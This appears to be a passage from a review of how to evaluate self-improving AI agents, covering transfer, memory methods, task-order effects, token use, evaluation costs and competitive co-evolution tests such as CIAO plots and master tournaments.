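Only two runs gained significantly more covered tasks than they lost, according to an exact test on the published counts at the 5% level. Both were banking runs; one gained 15 tasks and lost 4, and the other gained 11 and lost 2. Some individual losses look real. One evolved agent opened a customer's checking account but stopped before opening the savings account the customer had also requested, and its successes on that task fell from five in eight to none. The study's examples were chosen because they showed the largest changes, so chance probably exaggerated some of those changes.

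The agents were frozen for the new benchmarks. Agents from the banking runs attempted τ²-bench, which has 278 customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and telecoms companies, and coverage fell for seven of eight. Agents from the terminal runs attempted DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software-engineering tasks, and coverage rose for seven of eight.

This contrast is weak evidence that coding improvements transfer and customer-service improvements don't, because it has simpler explanations. The seeds already covered 96.2% and 97.5% of τ²-bench, which left little room to rise, and each fall was a point or less. On DeepSWE the seeds covered 57.5% and 77.0%, and the rises ranged from 1.8 to 8.0 points. The eight comparisons on each benchmark also share two seeds, so an unlucky round for one seed would make all four of its descendants look better. Reliability mostly moved in the direction opposite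 to coverage, rising for five of eight agents on τ²-bench and falling for six of eight on DeepSWE.

### Larger gains closer to home

Other experiments found clearer transfer, mostly between more similar tasks. Yu and colleagues had a system write skills from its failures on 16 online-shopping service tasks, then tested it on 86 other tasks from the same shop. The starting version solved 54.1% of them. Eight of nine evolved versions solved between 63.1% and 71.5%, and the ninth never used its skills on the test tasks. A similar experiment with airline tasks found no clear gain. The agent already solved 73% and 81% of the tasks in the two held-out sets, leaving few failures that the skills could fix.

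The best evidence on new layouts comes from robots. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6-Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot and kept written notes for each task. It revised the notes after each of up to 15 training episodes, and the researchers then froze them. On 15 tasks from the benchmark EBench, it succeeded in 83.1% of tests with layouts it had trained on and 87.5% with new ones. The same model without these notes scored 73.8% and 63.1%, so the notes added 9 percentage points on familiar layouts and 24 on new ones. In the median episode, only 11% of the robot's movement targets came within a centimetre of any position in its notes, so it was not simply replaying stored positions.

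Yao and colleagues also report the same success rate, 52%, on standard and randomised scenes in a second benchmark. This is weaker evidence of generalisation because the training episodes included both kinds of scene. In both benchmarks, each task had its own notes, so none of these results shows transfer from one task to another.

Transfer between domains is smaller. Kim and colleagues collected an agent's memories from six coding benchmarks, including programming contests, software repair and machine-learning research, then tested the agent on each benchmark using only memories from the other five. With GPT-5-mini, the share of tasks solved within three attempts rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, which works out from the published scores to 18 more tasks out of 491. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points.

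General lessons helped the agent more than records of its past actions. Raw command logs raised GPT-5-mini's average by only 1.1 points, and the agent sometimes copied a command that didn't work in its new setting. GPT-5 classified the cases in which memory had turned failure into success, and attributed only 5.5% of the benefit to specific algorithms. It attributed most of the rest to working practices, such as inspecting the files first and following the required output format.

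### Two contrasts in EvoPathBench

An agent that scores higher after learning may have been lucky, or may have improved for reasons other than what it stored. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoPathBench, a benchmark that separates some of these explanations. It is a trading simulation based on public cryptocurrency prices and generated data. It contains 1,800 task streams of five learning episodes each, and the agent has three chances to place orders in each episode. The score is the agent's return minus penalties for breaking trading limits and for excessive losses.

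The underlying model never changes, but the agent can revise stored material such as memories or written skills after every episode. The benchmark saves a frozen copy of this material at six checkpoints, $K_0$ to $K_5$, and tests each copy on episodes from which the agent cannot learn. Two contrasts then measure the effect of learning:

$$\mathrm{CEG} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y^{\text{on}} - Y^{\text{baseline}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{SUE} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y^{\text{on}} - Y^{\text{off}}\right].$$

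$Y^{\text{on}}$ is the evolving agent's score with its stored material available, and $Y^{\text{off}}$ is its score when the tester removes that material from the prompt. $Y^{\text{baseline}}$ is the score of an agent that went through the same stream without storing anything. The capability evolution gain (CEG) measures the total effect of the learning procedure. The state-use effect (SUE) measures how much the agent depends on the stored material during the test.

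The test episodes come in two kinds. Near episodes use new price paths and parameters. Shifted episodes also change how the agent sees the market or which opponents it trades against. These are the results after five learning episodes for six of the nine alternatives to the baseline:

| Method | CEG, near | CEG, shifted | SUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
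| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | 0.01 |
| SkillX | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reflection | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

SkillBoost, which drafts several versions of a skill document and tests them before choosing one, kept about a third of its gain on shifted episodes. The gain from SkillOpt, which makes small edits to a single document, turned into a loss on those episodes. Lin and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting to familiar conditions.

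The SUE column is a reason for caution about SkillOpt. Without its document, a SkillOpt agent is the same model as the baseline, so its CEG and SUE should differ only because of chance and small differences in set-up. But its CEG averages about 0.25 over near and shifted episodes, while its SUE is −0.03. If SUE weights the two kinds of episode equally, the discrepancy is about 0.28, as large as SkillOpt's whole loss on shifted episodes. The data therefore give little evidence that the document helped or harmed. For SkillBoost, CEG and SUE are both above 1.

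Even SkillBoost, whose average effect on shifted episodes is positive, can do worse than the baseline on a particular shifted episode. Lin and colleagues ran one of its final checkpoints 50 times each on one near and one shifted episode. It beat the baseline in 43 runs on the near episode but did worse in 48 runs on the shifted one, by an average of 1.86. Episode order also affected results. In one test, SkillOpt's gain was 5.6 with five episodes in their original order and −3.9 with the order reversed.

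A separate experiment links this gap to how revisions are selected. When a simple skill-writing system chose among four candidate revisions at each update instead of one, its near gain rose by 0.19 and its shifted gain fell by 1.46, because the wider search had found revisions that suited familiar conditions. Requiring each revision to improve the score without harming earlier cases raised the two gains by 0.37 and 1.42 respectively, which offset much of the loss in shifted gain.

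### Learned or drawn out

An on/off test shows that stored material affects the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent learned the material from experience. For example, a model might improve when its prompt tells it to check its work, even though it could have written that advice before attempting any tasks. The advice would then have drawn out an ability the model already had.

One way to test this is to replace the learned material with generic advice. Wang and colleagues isolated 16 changes from their evolved agents, added each one alone to the seed agent, and compared it with adding a reminder to check tools and verify results. Fifteen of the 16 changes gave higher reliability than the reminder. That makes a purely generic effect unlikely, but the reminder was a weak comparison because it lowered reliability in two of the four settings. Only 11 of the changes beat the unmodified seed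 agent. A stricter control would have the model write its own advice from a description of the environment, with no experience of it.

Gains from retries can also be mistaken for learning. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Yu and colleagues let an agent revise its memory after each failed attempt at a task, with up to four attempts. It solved 60.9% of the tasks, compared with 34.5% for a plain agent with one attempt. But the same agent with four attempts and an unchanged memory solved 58.6%. Learning therefore accounts for 2.3 of the 26.4 points, a difference well within chance variation ($p = 0.77$). On one task they studied more closely, learning clearly helped. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with the revised memory and 7 of 16 with the original.

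Coverage, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in several attempts, can partly distinguish new abilities from improved reliability. If the seed solves a task twice in eight attempts and the evolved agent solves it seven times, the agent has become more reliable at a task the model could already do. Solving a task that the seed never solved is better evidence of a new ability, but the seed may have been able to solve it occasionally. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight about two-thirds of the time.

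Yao and colleagues gave GPT-6-Astra's robot notes to Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose success rate rose from 23.8% to 53.8%. The notes clearly contained something that Gemini had not supplied for itself, but they could reflect GPT-6-Astra's general knowledge as well as its experience with the robot. This may not matter to a deployer, because reliability is equally useful whether the agent learned something new or drew on abilities it already had. It does matter for claims about adaptive capability, because an agent that only draws out existing abilities will stop improving once it has found the right prompt.

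### Forgetting and changed rules

An agent that adapts to one environment also has to keep what it learned there and revise it when the environment changes. EvoPathBench tests the two separately. In its retention streams, the agent has two episodes of one kind of market, followed by three of other kinds. The benchmark tests the original skill before and after those three and records the loss

$$L = \max(0,\; Y_{K_2} - Y_{K_5}).$$

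The baseline stores nothing, so it has nothing to forget, but its score still fell between the two tests in 23.6% of cases, with an average loss of 0.93. These losses come from chance, and Lin and colleagues subtract them from each method's result. After the subtraction, an agent that keeps recent episodes in its prompt comes out 0.69 better than the baseline. It cannot forget less than an agent with no memory, so the difference probably arises because it trades more steadily.

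SkillOpt's scores fell slightly less often than the baseline's but much further when they did. Its average loss was 1.45, but in its worst 10% of cases it lost 12.7 on average, compared with 7.5 for the baseline. A benchmark that reports only averages would not show this risk.

In the rule-change streams, the agent has three episodes under one market relation and two under its opposite. The benchmark tests it under the new relation before it has seen any examples, then again after one and after two. The revision gain after $j$ examples is

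$$\mathrm{REV}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Y_{K_{3+j}} - Y_{K_3}\right) - \left(Y^{\text{baseline}}_{K_{3+j}} - Y^{\text{baseline}}_{K_3}\right)\right].$$

None of the methods showed a statistically significant revision gain after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest average gain after two examples was 0.72, for a memory that stores a rule after a single episode. It started 0.63 below the baseline and finished 0.09 above it, so most of its gain came from catching up to the baseline. SkillBoost started 0.28 below the baseline, rose to 0.38 above it after one example, and fell back to the baseline after the second.

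One SkillBoost update shows how protection against forgetting can block a necessary revision. After the rule changed, a candidate document raised the score on the new task by 12.1 and lowered the average score on earlier tasks by 2.9. SkillBoost rejected it for doing worse on too many test cases. Those earlier tasks followed the old rule, so the lower scores may have reflected a change the agent needed, but an acceptance criterion that counts only wins and losses cannot distinguish forgetting from learning that something is no longer true.

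### Transfer of the improvement procedure

All these tests concern what an agent learned about its tasks. A self-improving agent might also learn better ways to improve, which could be useful in a new domain even if its task knowledge is not. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report this in *Hyperagents*, where the agent can edit the procedure that modifies it. Agents added persistent memory and performance tracking, and these improvements carried over to other domains. In one test, the researchers took procedures that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards and used them to improve agents that grade mathematics solutions.

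A test of this kind should start the evolved and original procedures from the same task agent, allow each the same number of modifications, and compare the gains. Otherwise a better starting agent could be mistaken for a better improver. *Beneath the Surface* included HyperAgents among its four methods, but it does not settle the question. Its final agents were frozen, so they could not use any improved procedure on the new benchmarks, where their reliability changed by +0.8, +0.3, −2.1 and +3.1 points.

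There is also some evidence that the improver matters less than the failures it learns from. Yu and colleagues rebuilt their system's skill-writing agent on separate software, following the same protocol. The original raised success on the 86 held-out shopping tasks by 11.9 points and the rebuilt version by 10.5. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 7.9 points in favour of the original to 4.7 in favour of the rebuilt version, so the comparison could have missed a substantial advantage for either.

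An agent can also improve how it searches its memory, which lies between task knowledge and the improvement procedure. In *EVOLVEMEM*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) let a system tune its own retrieval settings, such as how many memories to fetch and how to rank them. They report that settings tuned on one conversational-memory benchmark also helped on another, and conclude that the system had found universal principles of retrieval. Because both benchmarks test conversational memory, the result supports only the narrower claim that the settings transfer to a new environment of that kind.

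## Learning over a sequence of tasks

Most of the transfer experiments above froze the agent before testing it, so it began every test task in the same state. A deployed agent usually keeps learning as it works. To test this kind of learning, researchers use a task stream, an ordered sequence of tasks in which the agent keeps what it learned from earlier ones. Unlike the single repeated game in *EvoTest*, a stream usually mixes different tasks, so the score depends on how hard the current tasks are as well as on what the agent has learned.

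### One run is one history

The error formulas for ordinary benchmarks assume that an agent's results on different tasks are independent, which isn't true when the agent has memory. If it stores a false lesson after task 3, that lesson can hurt its results on any later task. In another run, the agent might happen to solve task 3 and never store the lesson.

Let $\rho$ be the average correlation, over repeated runs, between the results of two tasks in the same run. For $n$ tasks with a pass rate of $p$, the standard error of the average score is

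$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]}.$$

With 812 tasks, a pass rate of 55% and independent results, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. A correlation of only 0.01 between task results raises it to 5.3 points. Adding tasks then hardly helps, because the error can't fall below 5.0 points however long the stream is. Reducing it further requires more runs.

### Forward and backward transfer

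Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed the standard measures for neural networks that learn one task after another. The tester pauses after each task and tests the network on all $T$ tasks. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the score on task $j$ after learning task $i$, and $b_j$ the score on task $j$ before any learning. Then

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}, \qquad \mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\big), \qquad \mathrm{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\big(R_{i-1,i}-b_i\big).$$

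ACC is the average accuracy across all tasks after the system has trained on the last one. Backward transfer (BWT) is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, and a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer (FWT) is the effect of earlier learning on tasks the system has not yet trained on.

Suppose an office agent learns to handle bookings, then refunds, then reports:

| Tested after learning | Bookings | Refunds | Reports | Average |
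|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Bookings | 80% | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Refunds | 60% | 80% | 50% | 63% |
| Reports | 40% | 60% | 95% | 65% |

The average rises at every step and ends at 65%, but the agent loses 40 points on bookings and 20 on refunds, so its backward transfer is −30 points. An agent that reached 65% on each kind of task and stayed there would have the same final average and no forgetting. Forward transfer is +15 points, because the agent's score rose by 10 points on refunds and 20 on reports before it practised each task.

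Papers define forward transfer differently, so readers need to check which definition a paper uses. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares the score after learning a task with that of a separate model trained only on that task. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on a stage's new tasks before and after the agent practises at that stage. With the table's scores, the *EvoHarnessBench* definition gives +42.5 points instead of +15, because it measures how much the agent gains from practising refunds and reports, not how much learning bookings helped with them.

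Backward transfer is also a net figure, so it is zero when an agent gains ten old tasks and loses ten others. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, add a separate forgetting measure for agents with written memory, which is the agent's best result so far on each task minus its latest result. They found that many memory methods raised accuracy even though the agents forgot a good deal. But chance also affects this measure. An agent with no memory and a 50% chance of success on every attempt would show 25 points of "forgetting" after two tests of each task and 47 after five. As in EvoPathBench, the tester has to subtract what a no-memory agent appears to lose.

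### Two memory methods on web tasks

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested two well-known memory methods in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful attempts into short step-by-step procedures and shows the agent all of them. ReasoningBank writes general lessons from both successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones for each task. The benchmarks were WebArena (812 tasks on websites such as shops, maps and forums), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that require looking at images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). Most experiments used GPT-5-mini, with three complete runs per setting. After each task, the memory writer was told whether the agent had actually succeeded, which is more reliable feedback than many deployed agents get.

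The three benchmarks cover 12 domains, so comparing each of the two memory methods with no memory gives 24 results. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory in 17 of the 24, lower in five and unchanged in two. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

This is suggestive, but three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, and both methods are compared with the same baseline runs. If those runs had similar scores by chance, both methods would look unstable by comparison. The published results can be used to estimate roughly how much whole runs should vary by chance, because three independent attempts at a task with success probability $p$ give mixed results with probability $3p(1-p)$. Averaged over WebArena's six domains, the variance between runs was about 0.7 times the expected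 amount for the baseline, 1.1 times for Agent Workflow Memory and 2.1 times for ReasoningBank. Only ReasoningBank clearly varied more than it would if tasks were independent. Its effect also depended on the model, increasing the spread in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The average gains were small. In the default task order, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above the baseline on WebArena, with a p-value of 0.23. Three more runs of each agent lowered the p-value to 0.07. The six-run result implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between runs. With that much variation, a tester would need about ten runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point gain, so the study doesn't rule out a small benefit in the default order.

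Ye and colleagues then shuffled the tasks in two different ways:

| Agent | WebArena, default | WebArena, shuffled | VisualWebArena, default | VisualWebArena, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | – | 54.9% | – |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1%, 49.8% | 54.5% | 52.4%, 52.9% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8%, 50.7% | 55.6% | 56.0%, 56.4% |

Shuffling the WebArena tasks turned ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain over the baseline into an average loss of 4.5 points. The baseline starts every task afresh, so order doesn't affect it, and the loss shows that memory was lowering performance. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better with the tasks shuffled than in their default order.

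#### Why the gains disappeared

By default, the tasks run in order of their identification numbers, and the early ones are easier. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the baseline's success rate began near 75% and fell below 40% after about 150 tasks. The simple tasks may have been written first. An agent that starts with easy tasks fills its memory with procedures that worked and has fewer failures to learn from than one that starts with hard tasks.

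Shuffling also separates similar tasks, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. *LifeMem* (2026) reports a score of 44.1 when similar tasks arrive together and 39.6 in random order. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a system that uses memory to predict an agent's next steps. Its accuracy on household tasks was 42.4% in shuffled order and 38.0% with similar tasks grouped, possibly because early variety gave the memory a wider range of examples.

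The original papers reported larger gains from weaker starting points. Agent Workflow Memory raised WebArena scores from 32.7% to 36.3%, and ReasoningBank raised them from 46.7% to 53.9% on a subset of 684 tasks. With GPT-5-mini and a newer harness, the agent scored 55.3% on that subset without memory, higher than the older agent with memory. A strong agent may have less to learn from simple notes. But GPT-OSS-120B scored only 40.6% on the full benchmark without memory and 40.5% with ReasoningBank, so a strong baseline can't be the only reason for the smaller gains.

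Some memories were harmful in themselves. The agents could act only through a web browser, but the memory writer's instructions didn't mention this. The memory writer repeatedly recommended an API, a programming interface the agents couldn't reach. It also advised asking the user for confirmation, though no user was there to reply. An agent following that advice could wait until its time ran out.

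One bad method spread across tasks because it sometimes worked. When the map website failed to load a route, an agent estimated the driving time from the straight-line distance, using the haversine formula for distances on a sphere. The answer happened to pass, so the agent stored the method and used it again. The earlier the agent stored the method, the more often it retrieved the note in later tasks. Whether an agent stored the method during a run was largely chance, which helps explain how memory can make runs diverge.

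Ye and colleagues tried to repair the memories by telling the memory writer how each task was graded, which browser actions had failed and which kinds of advice to avoid. ReasoningBank's scores on the two shuffled orders rose by 2.9 and 1.1 points, but both stayed below the baseline. Misleading memories therefore explain part of the loss, and the rest remains unexplained.

### When the tools grow and the tasks stay the same

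An agent can get worse at old tasks even if it stores nothing. Ke and colleagues built *EvoHarnessBench* to test this by adding tools, skills or specialist agents to the harness in stages. The benchmark has 17 streams of three to six stages, made from 802 existing tasks in office software and professional computer work. Commonly needed tools are added first and rare ones later. Each task is introduced at the first stage that has everything it requires, and nothing is removed, so every old task remains solvable.

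At each stage of the "deployment" condition, a fresh agent with no memory attempts all the tasks introduced so far, so any drop in performance on old tasks beyond chance variation must come from the larger harness. The largest relative drop was 34.7%, when a Codex agent had to delegate work to a growing pool of specialists. The agent passed only about 5% of these tasks to begin with, so the absolute drop was under two percentage points, or roughly one or two tasks. The largest relative drops from growing sets of tools and skills were 5.3% and 4.0%, respectively.

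The evidence is better on how a growing pool does harm. On the office tasks, Ke and colleagues compared old tasks that the agent still solved with those it no longer did. In the tasks it no longer solved, the agent had more often stopped calling specialists it had used successfully before. Unneeded new specialists were not the main cause.

More tools also helped in some cases. An agent with the full catalogue passed 30.2% of the office tasks, compared with 26.0% with only the tools each task required, though it used almost three times as many tokens. Letting agents learn between stages improved results on the office tasks but not on the others. ReasoningBank raised the pass rate on office tasks from 30.2% to 36.9%, but on the professional tasks agents scored 11.1% with it and 12.2% without learning.

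A self-improving agent often adds to its memory and its tools at the same time. If it then fails an old task, the tester can't tell which addition was responsible without running the task with the old tools and with the new ones, each with and without the new memory.

### Token use as a sign of learning

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Eval*, argue that success rates can hide whether an agent is learning. An agent that is learning, they say, should use fewer tokens as it meets similar tasks. Their main experiment used 12 easy tasks on websites and local computers. Each agent did each task three times and then two variants of it, such as the same search for a different item. All the agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 except Codex, which ran GPT-5.5. The table gives average token use in thousands.

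| Agent | First run | Second run | Third run | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 79 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,059 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 94 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 116 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0% |
| Hermes | 356 | 271 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0% |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw had nearly the same success rate, but on one task OpenClaw used 31.2 times as many tokens, a difference that success rates don't measure. Much of that difference didn't come from learning. OpenClaw already used almost ten times as many tokens on the first run, mainly because it doesn't compress its prompts.

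Jiang and colleagues call OpenClaw's record "pseudo-evolution" because its token use on a typical task hardly changed over three runs. Its average token use fell by 41%, however, so it must have used far fewer tokens on a few tasks. GenericAgent's average fell by 68%. Eight of the benchmark's twelve authors also worked on *GenericAgent* (2026), which presents that agent as token-efficient, so the choice of token use as the main criterion needs independent support.

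Token use can fall without any useful learning. Jiang and colleagues note that Claude Code and Codex reuse cached prompts, which lowers their recorded token use. They also found OpenClaw memorising answers to repeated tasks. After three unrelated tasks, it used 13% fewer tokens than before on an identical task but 22% more on a variant. A 15-minute limit on Hermes, Claude Code and Codex can also reduce the tokens a failed attempt uses by cutting it short.

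An agent can also save effort by attempting fewer tasks. In *Adaptive Auto-Harness*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran one agent through a series of prediction markets in chronological order, while its stored instructions doubled in length. The share of markets it answered fell from 47.2% to 3.5%, and its accuracy over all markets went from 19.6 points above that of an unchanged agent to 20.7 points below. They didn't report its token use by stage, but declining a market should take far less work than researching it.

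Learning doesn't always reduce token use. Codex used so few tokens on its first run that it had little room to use fewer. In *EvoHarnessBench*, ReasoningBank improved performance on office tasks by 6.7 points but doubled token use. Falling token use is good evidence of learning only if success holds steady, the reduction extends to new variants, and an agent without memory doesn't show the same reduction on the same tasks.

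### A minimum protocol and its cost

These results suggest four requirements for a claim that an agent learns over a stream.

An agent that learns over a sequence of tasks should be compared with a no-memory baseline that has the same model, tools and limits and attempts the same tasks. Without this comparison, learning can be missed, because an agent's raw success rate can fall while it learns if the tasks get harder. The tester should also clear leftover files and browser sessions between tasks, unless reusing them is part of the claim being tested. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) measures such leftovers separately from learned material.

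When an evaluation uses repeated runs, each run must start with an empty memory. The sample size for judging the learning procedure is the number of runs, not the number of tasks.

Averaging out the effect of task order requires runs in several orders, because repeated runs in one order all share its effect. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 from the model's randomness on a set of household tasks. If the two are independent, nine runs in one order leave a standard error of 1.8 points, three runs in each of three orders leave 1.1, and one run in each of nine orders leaves 0.7. The nine-order design gives the most precise average, but separating the two sources of variation requires repeated runs within an order. Current practice often falls short of these multi-order designs. For example, *Delivered, Not Used* (2026)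 uses four runs per configuration on 500 SWE-bench tasks, all in one order.

To retest old tasks, the tester saves a copy of the agent partway through the sequence, tests the copy on tasks it has already attempted, and gives the final agent the same test. The agent may not update its memory during either test. The baseline's repeated runs show how many results would change by chance.

Ye and colleagues paid about $25 to run GPT-5-mini once through WebArena's 812 tasks. At that price, running the learning agent three times in each of three task orders would cost $225, and three baseline runs would cost $75. Retesting 100 old tasks twice in each of the nine learning runs would add about $55, for a total of $355, compared with $50 for a single run of each agent. If memory doubles the learning agent's token use, as ReasoningBank did on the office tasks, the total would be closer to $640. Retesting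 every earlier task after each new one would cost about $10,000 per run, so retesting has to be limited to a few checkpoints.

Nine runs are affordable for a small model on web tasks but not for every kind of self-improvement. Nine runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, at about $22,000 each, would cost nearly $200,000. A researcher with a fixed budget can run more streams by shortening each one, but may then miss slow learning or late forgetting.

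Some streams must also stay in chronological order, because an agent that forecasts events in March must not learn from April's results first. Liu and colleagues kept their streams in this order and compared each evolving agent with an unchanged one. Four of the 16 evolving agents did worse overall. They also froze some agents partway and found that the more the incoming tasks changed, the further these fell behind the agents that kept learning. They had only one history for each configuration, so they couldn't tell how much of any agent's result was luck. Repeating the same stream from an empty memory would measure that, and starting at several dates would show whether the gain depends on one period.

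## Progress measured against opponents that also improve

When two agents learn by competing, each one's improvement makes the other's task harder, whereas an agent that learns from a task stream doesn't change which tasks arrive next. This happens in self-play, where an agent trains against versions of itself, and in competitive co-evolution, where populations of agents evolve by trying to beat each other. Researchers usually score such agents by how often they win, but the meaning of a win rate changes as the opponent changes.

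### The Red Queen effect

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that groups of species go extinct at a roughly constant rate. In a static environment, useful adaptations should accumulate and extinction should become rarer. To explain the constant rate, Van Valen proposed that each species' adaptations make the environment worse for the others, so all of them must keep adapting to hold their place. He named the effect after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay where she is. The Red Queen Gödel Machine borrows the name. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) describes how Cliff and Miller dealt with the same effect when they evolved simulated pursuers and evaders in the 1990s.

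Suppose an attacking agent and a defending agent both change during a long run, and the tester saves a copy of each at the start and at the end. These invented figures give the attacker's win rate in four cases:

| What happened | Old attacker, old defender | New attacker, new defender | New attacker, old defender | Old attacker, new defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both improved | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
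| Neither changed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the attacker improved | 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Only the defender changed, and got worse | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |

The run produces only the first two win rates. A steady 50% could mean that both sides improved or that neither did, and a rise to 70% could come from a better attacker or a worse defender. Matches between old and new copies distinguish these cases, but they can miss cycling. If both agents go through several strategies and return to their original ones, all four win rates are 50%, and only copies saved in between would reveal the changes.

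### Current, past and unseen opponents

To measure progress, a tester has to compare an old and a new version of an agent against the same opponents. Let $w(a,b)$ be the score of agent $a$ against opponent $b$. For a set of opponents $B$, the progress from the old version to the new one is

$$\Delta_B = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\big[w(a_{\text{new}},b)-w(a_{\text{old}},b)\big].$$

*Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (Miconi, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of progress, which correspond to different choices of $B$. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is against previous opponents, and global progress is against all possible opponents.

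An agent can improve against one opponent without improving on average across all opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches from always playing rock to always playing paper does better against an opponent who always plays rock. But rock and paper each beat one move, lose to one and draw with themselves, so the player's average result against all three moves stays the same.

Nobody can test an agent against all possible opponents, so researchers estimate global progress from a sample. Opponents from later in the same run are useful because the agent never trained against them, but they descend from opponents that it did train against. Opponents from a separate run are a better test. *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, by Miconi and Channon, recommends them for judging overall performance. Even these opponents may share weaknesses with the agent's training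 opponents if both runs used the same learning method and environment.

### Replaying the history of a run

Cliff and Miller's test is called CIAO, for "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponents". During the run, the researcher saves the best individual of each generation on both sides. Afterwards, the best predator of each generation plays the best prey of that generation and of every earlier one, and the scores form a triangle of shaded cells. If the predators made steady progress, each should beat the oldest prey by the widest margin, and the shading should change smoothly across the triangle. Regular cycling should produce diagonal bands, because a predator will beat some past prey and lose to others in a repeating pattern.

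Published plots are rarely so clear. Of the 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock examined, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern of lines and rectangles. None had regular bands. They then evolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players, each player with its own probabilities of choosing the three moves. With a simple genetic encoding, the populations cycled about every 40 generations and produced the expected bands. But tartan patterns could come from either irregular cycles or random drift, so a CIAO plot alone cannot distinguish the two.

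In Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano's master tournament, every saved predator plays every saved prey, including those from later generations, so the results fill a square table instead of a triangular one. The table of four cases above is a master tournament with two generations. To look for progress, the tester picks one opponent, such as the prey of the last generation, and checks whether successive predators do better against it. If a predator loses to prey that its ancestors could beat, its lineage has lost an ability.

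For a run of 500 generations, the full square requires 250,000 pairings. Miconi and Channon reduced this to 2,500 by using only every tenth generation, which keeps the long-term trends but can miss brief setbacks. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2011) uses a dominance tournament, in which a new champion counts as dominant only if it beats every earlier dominant champion in comparisons of 288 games each. This method needs fewer matches because the list of dominant champions stays short. The record is incomplete, because an earlier individual that never became dominant may still beat the latest champion.

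### Predator and prey robots

Simione and Nolfi (2019) used these tests in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* to find out whether co-evolution could produce lasting progress. The predators and prey were simulated wheeled robots controlled by small neural networks. Predators scored higher the sooner they touched the prey, and prey scored higher the longer they avoided being touched. The two scores added up to 1.

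Each population had 80 robots. In one phase of the main method, ten predators evolved for 100 generations against ten prey chosen to be strong and to have different weaknesses. The ten evolved predators and the original 80 then faced all 80 prey, and the best 80 of these 90 predators survived. The 70 prey not used in training worked like validation tasks, filtering out predators that had improved only against their training opponents. The prey evolved in the same way in alternate phases.

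A simplified version trained robots against the ten opponents with the highest average scores, whether or not those opponents differed from one another. A plain version had every robot play every opponent and kept no validation opponents. Simione and Nolfi ran each version five times for 150,000 generations.

With the main method, the predators improved over the run, but their score against contemporary prey fell. At the end, they scored about 0.25 against current prey and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey scored about 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000, so those early predators scored only about 0.1, less than half what the final predators scored against the same prey. Someone who watched only the score against contemporaries would have concluded that the predators were getting worse.

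Progress slowed before the run ended. Predators from generation 80,000 were significantly better against the final prey than those from generation 30,000, but predators from generation 140,000 were not significantly better than those from generation 40,000. With only five runs, small improvements could have gone undetected. The simplified version produced similar long-term progress, while the plain version produced none, apart from one result that could easily be chance among so many comparisons. Every robot in the plain version faced all 80 opponents, so a lack of variety within each generation's tests doesn't explain its failure.

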